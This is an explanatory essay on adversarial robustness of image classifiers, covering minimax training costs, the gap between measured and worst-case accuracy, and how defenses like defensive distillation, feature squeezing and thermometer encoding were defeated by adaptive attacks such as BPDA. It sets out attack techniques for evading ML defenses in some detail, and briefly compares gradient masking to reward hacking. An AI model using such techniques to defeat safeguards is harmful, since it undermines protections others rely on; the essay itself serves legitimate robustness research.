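# Why cheap defenses sometimes outscore minimax training in published robustness results

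## How robustness is measured and what minimax training costs

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to cause mistakes. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer. The most trusted defense is minimax training, which most papers call adversarial training. The developer attacks the model throughout training and trains it on the worst inputs the attack finds.

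Minimax training works to a degree but takes a lot of compute, so researchers have proposed many defenses that need less. These include extra terms in the training loss, transformations of the input, random noise, filters and, for language models, added instructions. Many of these defenses scored higher on robustness than minimax training, but most lost their lead once someone designed an attack for the specific defense. How a weak defense can get a high score depends on what the score measures.

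### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that is close to an ordinary input but that the model misclassifies. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) requires that the distance between an original image x and an altered image x′ be small, and that the model give x′ a class other than the true class of x. What counts as small depends on the rule for measuring distance, called a norm, and the maximum distance allowed, called the perturbation budget ε.

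Most of the research on image classifiers uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the model receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single number. A budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers at once, each by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

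The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This lets the attacker change a single value by half its range, or every value in the image by about 0.009. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. Scores under different norms or budgets are therefore not comparable, even on the same dataset.

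The norm and the budget are only part of the threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, what they know and what they can query. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and defense, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how the model's loss responds to a small change in each input value. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs, often with a limit on the number of queries.

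Carlini and colleagues argue that an evaluation should assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defense works. They would let the defender keep secret only things like freshly drawn random numbers. Resistance to white-box attackers implies resistance to black-box ones, but not the reverse. They also require the attacker to stay within the threat model, so someone who needs a larger ε than the defense allowed for has learned something useful but has not broken the defense.

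They also concede that norm-bounded changes are a "highly limited" picture of what real attackers do. But they argue that these changes are still worth studying because an exact budget makes claims falsifiable, and because a model that fails under this budget will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers.

Random testing cannot replace testing with an attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that fails on one input in a billion has a more than 99.9% chance of passing a million random trials. But an attacker searching for that input may find it quickly.

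### The minimax objective and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training chooses the model's weights θ so as to minimise the average loss L, a number that is high when the model's prediction fits the correct label badly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

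In the minimax objective, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change δ can cause for an image x with label y. The expectation averages these highest losses over the data distribution 𝒟, and the outer minimum selects the weights that make this average lowest. If the average were near zero, almost no image would have an allowed change that fools the model, regardless of the attack used to search for one. The objective is attractive because it covers every change the threat model allows, whereas earlier defenses targeted particular known attacks.

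The difficulty is that nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues substitute an attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Run the image through the network and back to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value.
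3. Move each value by a fixed step α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, K.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used K = 7, α = 2 and ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. A colour value of 100, for example, can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 95 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, the first six steps raise it to 97, 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The seventh raises it to 109, which is clipped to 108. The other 3,071 values are adjusted in the same way, in parallel. One ordinary training step then updates the weights, using the attacked images instead of the originals.

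Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, guarantees that a step computed this way lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

The quality of the substitute attack matters a good deal. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. When Mądry and colleagues trained on its output at larger budgets, the network overfitted to that narrow set of examples and had no robustness against PGD. PGD looked far more dependable. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher losses, though they allowed that isolated points with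 such losses might exist.

### What the inner loop costs

The attack has to run again for every batch of images, because the worst change to an image depends on the current weights and the weights change after every batch. Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as a weight update. Training with K attack steps per batch therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or eight times as much for K = 7.

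In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report training times for a network on CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail-sized images. Ordinary training took 780 minutes (13 hours), and 7-step minimax training took 5,418 minutes (nearly four days), just under seven times as long. For minimax training on ImageNet, a standard set of much larger photographs, they note that one group had used 128 high-end GPUs and another 53.

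Minimax training has since come to use more compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe 10 attack steps as common practice for CIFAR-10 and estimate that this takes nine times the compute of ordinary training. (Counting each attack step as a full training step would give eleven times. The figure is probably lower because an attack step can skip the gradients for the weights.) Their best model trained on 300 million synthetic images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It classified 74% of test images correctly under attack at ε = 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists a Bartoldson model first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers.

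More computing power alone will not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate that robustness levels off near 90%, and that matching people would take around 10³⁰ operations. People also score only about 90% on the attacked images, because attacks at this budget change roughly one image in ten so much that its old label no longer fits.

Minimax training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 87.3% after minimax training. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same architecture, still finds a substantial drop. The finished model takes no extra computation to run, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, so the added computation falls entirely on whoever trains it. Many people have looked for a defense that gets the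 same robustness from one pass per update, because it would save the developer about seven-eighths of the computation and perhaps several points of clean accuracy.

### The 2018 yardstick

Cheap defenses are usually compared with the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues at ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined defenses accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018, they listed this model's accuracy under attack at 47% and could not refute the claims made for it. In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, an ordinarily trained network scored 95% on clean images and 0% under a 20-step PGD attack, so 47% was a large gain, though the model was still far from secure.

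The 47% is a measured robust accuracy, the share of test images the model still classified correctly under the attacks that were run, so it depends on the choice of attacks. In the original tests by Mądry and colleagues, the model scored 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a fixed set of four attacks on a released version and measured 44.04%, compared with a previously reported 47.04%. Scores for this defense at the same budget therefore range from 56% to 44%, almost entirely because the attacks differ.

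### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the attack's shortfall

A user of the model would like to know its worst-case accuracy, the share of images that stay correctly classified under every allowed change. An attack can fail on an image either because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the attack missed one. The measured score counts both kinds of image as robust, so it is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) warn in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that this bound may be arbitrarily loose. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry, noting that an attacker needs only one successful method to show that a defense fails, whereas the defender has to show that no method can succeed.

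A proof bounds worst-case accuracy from below. A verifier is a program that reasons about all allowed changes to an image at once and tries to establish that none of them alters the answer. The share of images for which it succeeds is the certified accuracy. Images that it cannot settle count as failures, even if they are in fact robust. Putting the two bounds together:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

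The right-hand gap can be written as a term of its own:

**measured robust accuracy = worst-case accuracy + the attack's shortfall**

The shortfall is the share of images for which an adversarial example exists within the budget but the attack failed to find it. It is usually unknown, because measuring it requires solving for the exact worst case on every test image. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm for it that stays fast as the problem grows.

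For small networks the calculation is feasible. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the network and the budget as one system of linear and whole-number constraints, and had a solver find either an adversarial example or a proof of robustness for every test image. They did this for networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and compared the result with PGD. Their error rates, turned into accuracies, give the shortfall directly for four networks of the same design, each at its own ℓ∞ budget (on a 0–1 scale):

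| ε | Measured with PGD | Exact worst case | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 points |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 points |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 points |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 points |

The developers of these networks had trained them to make proofs easier, not to make PGD fail, but PGD still missed almost ten percentage points of error at the largest perturbation budget. For a minimax-trained network of the same size, Tjeng and colleagues could not settle every image within their 20-minute limit per image, so they could only place its worst-case accuracy between 92.79% and 95.79% at ε = 0.1.

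On CIFAR-10 the bounds can be much further apart. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained two networks of the same architecture for ε = 8/255. The minimax-trained network classified 41.99% of images correctly under attack, but the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images robust in 1,000 seconds, and Melis et al. put the network's certified accuracy at about zero. They trained the other network partly on a provable upper limit for the loss. Its accuracy was 36.69% under attack and 35.84% by proof, so its worst-case accuracy is known to within one percentage point, but its clean accuracy was only 53.69%.

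The minimax-trained network is probably the more robust of the two, because stronger attacks have only slightly reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model over the years, but the bounds do not prove it. The best certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for this setting is 40.39%, far below the 74% that the best minimax-trained model keeps under attack. For most defenses, attack scores are the only available evidence of robustness.

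Attack scores and certificates also take different evidence to refute. Jung and Szyller (2026) observe in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single adversarial example inside the certified region refutes a certificate but does not contradict a robust accuracy of, say, 55%, which already allows for failures. To overturn the 55%, a critic has to build a better attack and run it over the test set.

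In a hypothetical example, defense A has a worst-case accuracy of 5%, but its evaluation overestimates this by 50 points. Defense B has a worst-case accuracy of 45%, and its evaluation overestimates this by 2 points. A scores 55% and B scores 47%, so A ranks higher even though its worst-case accuracy is 40 points lower.

- A scores 5 + 50 = 55%.
- B scores 45 + 2 = 47%.

A leads by eight points, although it protects 50 of every 1,000 test images and B protects 450. The weaker defense scores higher whenever the difference in shortfall (here 48 points) is larger than the difference in worst-case accuracy (here 40). Running the same attack on both does not prevent this, because the shortfall depends on the model as well as the attack. If a stronger attack later cuts A's shortfall to 5 points and B's to 1, the scores become 10% and 46%, so B leads even though neither model has changed.

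A shortfall as large as A's can occur when the defense makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial inputs, which is called gradient masking. It can also occur when the evaluation gives the attack too few steps, restarts or queries to find those inputs.

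## Defensive distillation and other early defenses, 2014–2017

Gradient masking turned up early in a cheap version of minimax training itself. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed training on images from their single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

With only one attack step per batch, training takes about twice the computation of ordinary training.

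### A model that spoils its own attack

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio scaled single-step training up to ImageNet, using a variant that steps towards the class the model rates least probable. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) re-examined the resulting network, an Inception v3 classifier. At a budget of 16/256, the single-step attack caused a 69.6% error rate on an ordinary Inception v3 and 26.6% on the hardened one, which already misclassified 22.0% of clean images.

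Tramèr and colleagues point out that training can reach a low loss on attacked images in two ways. The loss can be low everywhere within the attack budget, which is what the developer wants. Or the loss surface can curve sharply near each image, so that the gradient there points in a poor direction and the attack's single large step lands somewhere harmless. Training can find the second solution because the weights determine both the model's answers and the gradient that the attack follows. The researchers compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

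To avoid relying on the misleading gradient at the original image, the attack uses half its perturbation budget on a random step before computing the gradient. A colour value of 100 first moves to 92 or 108, then moves another 8 up or down according to the gradient at the new point. The attack still computes only one gradient and stays within the same budget, but it raised the hardened network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than following the gradient at the original image. The hardened network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), but they pointed in the wrong direction.

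A second warning sign came from a transfer attack, in which images computed on an undefended Inception v4 caused 36.3% error on the hardened network, more than the direct attack did. An attacker with access to the weights could always use those same images, so a direct attack that causes less error than a transferred one must be missing adversarial examples.

Adding the random step to the training attack did not fix the problem in the paper's MNIST experiment. The network scored over 90% against the randomised step but 18.0% against 20-step PGD. Researchers later found single-step training that did work. The paper's own remedy, ensemble adversarial training, trains on some attacked images generated with other, fixed networks, whose gradients the model in training cannot influence. On Inception v3, this cut the error under the worst transfer attack tried from 40.8% to 33.4%, but the model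 remained about as vulnerable as before to the randomised step when the attacker had full access to the network.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defense that needs no attack during training at all. It changes the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's logits z into probabilities p, by dividing the logits by a temperature T:

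$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The procedure is:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, for example T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities as new labels. A badly written 7 might get the label "60% seven, 40% one".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these labels, again at T = 100.
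4. Use the second network at T = 1.

Defensive distillation adds one more ordinary training run. Papernot and colleagues argued that the softer labels discourage overconfidence and produce a smoother model, whose output changes less when the input changes a little. Attackers look for inputs with large gradients, so small gradients should make a model more robust. After distillation, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images before. Papernot and colleagues conceded that their explanation of why the model stays smooth after the return to T = 1 needed more formal analysis.

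An early test of defensive distillation used an attack that changes the most influential pixels by a large amount, up to a limit of 112 input values. The test used 100 images from each dataset and targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke the defense with a small modification of the pixel-picking attack, mainly dividing the logits by T before the softmax. They followed it with new attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which appeared at a security conference in 2017. These search for the smallest change that makes the target class's logit the largest. The attack success rates were as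 follows, with the average ℓ2 size of the change in brackets where the attack minimises it:

| Attack | Dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-picking, Papernot and colleagues | MNIST | 95.89% | 0.45% |
| Pixel-picking, Papernot and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 87.89% | 5.11% |
| Modified pixel-picking, Carlini and Wagner | MNIST | 86% | 96.4% |
| ℓ2 attack on logits, Carlini and Wagner | MNIST | 100% (1.76) | 100% (2.2) |
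| ℓ2 attack on logits, Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10 | 100% (0.33) | 100% (0.60) |

The 100% figures count an attack as successful however much it changes the image, so the size of the change is more informative. Distillation increased it by a quarter on MNIST and by more than three-quarters on CIFAR-10. But for the easiest wrong class, the average change on the distilled CIFAR-10 network was only 0.36, within the now-common ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

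The temperature experiments are probably the clearest evidence against defensive distillation. In the original tests on MNIST, raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 cut the attack success rate from 91% to 0.45%. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their ℓ2 attack, temperature had essentially no effect on how much an image had to change to be misclassified (a correlation of −0.05).

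### How large logits remove the gradient

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, L = −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives the true class y. At T = 1, differentiating with respect to the input gives

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\left(\nabla_x z_y - \sum_{j\neq y} w_j \nabla_x z_j\right), \qquad w_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_y}$$

The weights w_j add up to 1, so the bracket is the difference between the gradient of the true class's logit and a weighted average of the other classes' logit gradients. This difference is multiplied by one minus the true-class probability, so the gradient shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the true class.

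With two classes and a logit gap g between them, the factor is 1/(1 + e^g):

- For a gap of 3, it is 1/(1 + 20.1), or about 0.047.
- For a gap of 300, it is about 5 × 10⁻¹³¹.

The 32-bit numbers common in neural networks cannot represent a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the second factor becomes exactly zero. Multiplying all logits by 100 also makes the bracket 100 times larger, which is far too little to compensate. The sign of zero is zero, so the fast gradient sign method leaves the image unchanged, and PGD stays at its random starting point.

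Multiplying a model's logits by a positive constant doesn't change its decisions, because the model picks the class with the largest logit whether the gap is 3 or 300. An adversarial image that fooled the model before the multiplication still fools it afterwards. Worst-case accuracy is therefore unchanged, and the measured score rises only because the attack misses more of the adversarial images that exist.

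Distillation does roughly this multiplication. During training the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger in order to make confident predictions, and step 4 then removes the division. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Dividing by T again brings a gap of 300 back to 3 and restores the gradient. An attack that works on the logits directly never meets the problem. (Later attacks use losses that do not depend on the scale of the logits.)

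But the fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after the division, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. Another of their attacks needed no gradients from the distilled network. They computed images that an ordinary network misclassified by a wide margin, and when the margin was wide enough, all of the images fooled the distilled network too.

Papernot and other colleagues described gradient masking as a general problem in 2016. According to *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), they concluded that hiding gradients can have only limited success because adversarial examples transfer between models. Both defenses described so far mask gradients, distillation by making them vanish and single-step training by making them misleading. Athalye and colleagues later divided the gradient masking that results from how a defense is built into three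 types.

### Feature squeezing against adversarial training

Xu and colleagues simplified the network's input instead of changing the network. One of their "squeezers" rounds colour values to fewer levels, and another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Their detector runs the network on the original and the squeezed image and rejects the input if the two sets of probabilities differ too much. It caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10, in tests using eleven attacks by an attacker unaware of the defense.

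They also compared a single squeezer with adversarial training on MNIST. The squeezer turned every pixel black or white, which they call "almost cost-free". Under the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, the squeezed network kept 93.03% accuracy and a network trained on that attack kept 92.38%. A PGD-trained network was more accurate than the squeezed network at ε = 0.2 and 0.3, but at ε = 0.4 its accuracy fell to 14.84% while the squeezed network kept 87.60%.

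The comparison favoured the filter in two ways. The attacker had full access to the network but did not know about the filter, so the attacks targeted the adversarially trained model directly but did not account for the filter. The largest gap also came at ε = 0.4, above the maximum of 0.3 used in training.

Still, part of the filter's robustness was real. A black pixel has the value 0, so raising it by 0.4 leaves it below the cutoff of 0.5, and it stays black. Tramèr and colleagues found that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are fully black or white, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can therefore flip at most about 6% of the pixels. The filter does not protect photographs in this way, and its protection was narrow even on MNIST. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees before attacking, accuracy fell to 65% for both their own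 black-and-white filter and the network of Mądry and colleagues.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, then attacked the squeezers with knowledge of how they worked. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they checked after each attack step whether the rounded image was misclassified, and restarted the search from random points. Their attack succeeded against the recommended squeezers on every correctly classified image they tried. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 3 bits raised the average ℓ2 perturbation from 0.214 to 0.945, which they still considered imperceptible. The median filter did not raise it (0.205). They also defeated the combined detector.

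Xu and colleagues replied with their own test on MNIST, using a different network and a much stricter detection threshold. The adaptive attack succeeded 68% of the time when any wrong class counted as a success, but only 1% of the time once they limited each pixel's change to 0.3. The 68% result fairly corrects a claim of total defeat, but the 1% result is weak evidence of robustness because the attack minimised ℓ2 distance and they clipped its output afterwards. An attacker facing a limit of 0.3 per pixel would search within that limit from the start.

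Attackers could also evade the feature squeezing detector without knowing about it. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) did so on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by running existing attacks at stronger settings, with little visible distortion. There were already signs of this weakness in the original results, where the detector caught only 21% of successful CIFAR-10 examples from the fast gradient sign method, which makes larger changes than more refined attacks.

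### Ten detectors

Feature squeezing was one of many attempts to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten other detectors, from seven papers, against three kinds of attacker. One did not know that a detector existed, one knew the detection method but not the trained parameters, and one knew everything about the detector.

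Six of the ten detectors did much worse than originally reported even against the first attacker, simply because the attack was stronger than those used in the original evaluations. One detector, which reads the network's inner layers, caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

For the second attacker, Carlini and Wagner often merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class, "adversarial", and attacked it like an ordinary network. All ten detectors failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. A detector that had caught 98% of attacks on MNIST let through every tailored example, though these examples needed about 10% more distortion.

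Some defenses appeared to work only because of quirks in the dataset. One detector identified adversarial digits by their unusual weights on certain components of the image. These components corresponded mostly to the border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST and which attacks tend to brighten slightly. The difference between adversarial and clean images disappeared on CIFAR-10.

The tailored attacks could also fail for superficial reasons. Another detector runs the network many times with random units switched off and flags images on which the answers disagree. It still caught 60% of the examples from the first tailored attack, because the attack's loss used probabilities, which vary over many orders of magnitude, instead of logits. Carlini and Wagner had to design a different loss to defeat the detector. If they had stopped at the first attack, the detector would have looked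 fairly robust.

### Where the field stood at the end of 2017

These papers showed that surviving existing attacks was not enough to show that a defense worked. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner urged designers to find out why an attack fails before crediting the defense. Tramèr and colleagues advised testing both transfer and direct attacks, and the study of ten detectors warned against relying on MNIST alone. He and colleagues found that combining several weak defenses did not produce a strong one.

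Researchers had not settled whether minimax training worked where other defenses had failed. Carlini and Wagner still wrote in November 2017 that no defense could classify adversarial examples correctly, while Tramèr and colleagues thought adversarial training held the most promise but noted that it was hard to extend to ImageNet. No one had shown that a low-compute defense could not work, either. Each refutation applied only to particular defenses and often required a new or modified attack, so researchers could still reasonably claim that the next defense was different.

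## The ICLR 2018 defenses and obfuscated gradients

ICLR 2018 accepted thirteen papers on defenses against adversarial examples, nine of which claimed robustness to white-box attackers without offering a proof. Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine, each under the threat model its designers had chosen. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are gradient masking that results from how a defense is built. The attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partially, but could not lower the scores of the two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

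Iterative attacks such as PGD follow the gradient, and each of the seven defenses contained something that left these attacks without a useful one. Running such attacks against a new defense had become standard practice by then, so a lack of testing does not explain the failures.

### Claimed and re-measured accuracy

The "claimed" column gives the accuracy the designers reported under their strongest attack, and the last column what Athalye and colleagues measured. Budgets are ℓ∞ on a 0–1 scale unless marked otherwise, so 0.031 is the usual 8/255.

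| Defense | Dataset and budget | Claimed | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (recodes pixel values as bits) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (filter the image) | ImageNet, ℓ2 | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detects attacks) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | not proposed as a defense | 5% |
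| Stochastic activation pruning (switches off random units) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | shown as a curve | 0%, later corrected to 0.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans the image with a generative model) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (rebuilds the image with a generative model) | MNIST, ℓ2 | 92–99% | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |
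| **Minimax training** | **CIFAR-10, 0.031** | **46%** | **47%** |

Only rows with the same dataset and perturbation budget are comparable, but the CIFAR-10 rows with a budget of 0.031 show the reversal. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training led minimax training by more than 30 points in claimed accuracy, and thermometer encoding alone and PixelDefend were about level with minimax training. When accuracy was re-measured, minimax training led the next-best defense by 17 points.

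Cascade adversarial training is the low-compute method whose robustness claim held up. It generates iterative attacks once, on an earlier model, and generates only single-step attacks while training the final model. Its original evaluation used a strong attack, so its published score was already low. At the same perturbation budget of 0.015, minimax training keeps over 70% accuracy.

### Shattered gradients

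Athalye and colleagues call a gradient shattered when it is missing or wrong because the defense contains an operation without a useful derivative. Suppose, for example, that a filter rounds every pixel value to one decimal place before the image reaches the classifier. Both 0.62 and 0.621 become 0.6, so the derivative is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. But an attacker can still change the classifier's input by raising 0.62 by the full budget of 0.031. The result, 0.651, rounds to 0.7, so the classifier's input changes by about three times as much as the original pixel did.

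For a filter g, a classifier f and a current image x̂, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} = J_g(\hat{x})^{\top}\,\nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(\hat{x})}$$

Here J_g holds the filter's own derivatives. For rounding these are all zero, which wipes out the useful gradient on the right. A filter has to leave ordinary images recognisable, however, so g(x) is close to x, and the derivative of x with respect to itself is 1. The attack therefore replaces J_g with the identity:

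$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker filters the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image, and applies that gradient to the unfiltered one. If the filter's output does not resemble its input, the attacker can instead take derivatives from any smooth function that approximates the filter. Athalye and colleagues named this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

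The attacker uses the stand-in only on the backward pass. When the stand-in also replaced the defense on the forward pass, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times weaker against thermometer encoding, probably because it then searched for images that fool the stand-in rather than the real defense.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, defended ImageNet classifiers by filtering the input images. One of their two best filters drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly, and the other rebuilds the image from patches of clean images (quilting). They attributed the filters' strength to randomness and a "non-differentiable nature". Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the identity, combined with averaging over the randomness, to reduce accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered.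 After corresponding with the defense's designers, Athalye and colleagues noted that quilting may hold up better against an attacker who does not know the defender's exact quilting procedure.

Gradients can also shatter even when every operation has a derivative. The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality uses the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours inside the network. The gradient of its score is computed as if those neighbours stay the same, but other images become the nearest as the input changes. The designers' adaptive attack on the detector never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector's gradient and generated images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

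### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, changed how the network receives its input. One explanation of adversarial examples holds that neural networks respond too linearly, so many small changes add up to a large one. Thermometer encoding is meant to break the linearity by replacing each pixel value x with l bits:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

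With ten levels, a value of 0.66 exceeds the thresholds 0.1 to 0.6 but not 0.7, so its code is 1111110000. A value of 0.71 becomes 1111111000.

Small changes to a pixel often leave its thermometer code unchanged. With a budget of 0.031, an attacker can move a value of 0.66 anywhere between 0.629 and 0.691 without flipping a bit, but can push 0.68 past the threshold at 0.7. Values within 0.031 of one of the nine thresholds make up 56% of the range, so in a photograph with evenly spread values, the attacker could flip a bit in more than half of them. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) makes the related argument that thermometer encoding essentially rounds each pixel to one of a few levels, and that rounding is unlikely to protect CIFAR-10 models. Rounding did help on MNIST, where few pixels lie near the cutoff.

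Each bit of a thermometer encoding is a step function of the pixel value, flat everywhere except at its threshold, so ordinary PGD gets a gradient of zero. Buckman and colleagues therefore built an attack for the encoded inputs, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). Under LS-PGA at ε = 0.031, a network with thermometer encoding and no adversarial training kept 50% accuracy. When they also trained on the output of a seven-step LS-PGA attack, accuracy rose to 79.16%. They reported this as an increase from 50.00% for the previous state of the art, the same figure that Mądry and colleagues had measured for minimax training under 7-step PGD.

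For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with ramps:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1)$$

For x = 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up gives back the code 1111110000. (The paper prints a rounding down, evidently a slip, since that would turn all ten entries into zeros.) Each of the first six entries rises by the same amount as x, and the last four stay at zero, so the gradient of the loss L for this pixel becomes

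$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{6} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k}$$

The network computes the terms on the right from the real bits in the usual way. The estimate is rough. For example, it gives no weight to the seventh bit, the next one that an increase would switch on. But it still points in a useful direction often enough to find adversarial examples over many steps.

The new attack reduced accuracy with thermometer encoding alone to 1% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031, no better than an undefended network. For the version with adversarial training, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy under LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with their own attack. Minimax training without the encoding reaches 47% in their summary and 50% in their graph of accuracy against perturbation budget, so adding thermometer encoding lowered accuracy by 17 to 20 points.

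The cause is probably the attack used in training. The network learned to withstand LS-PGA but was not trained against anything stronger. Networks trained on single-step attacks had failed against PGD for a similar reason.

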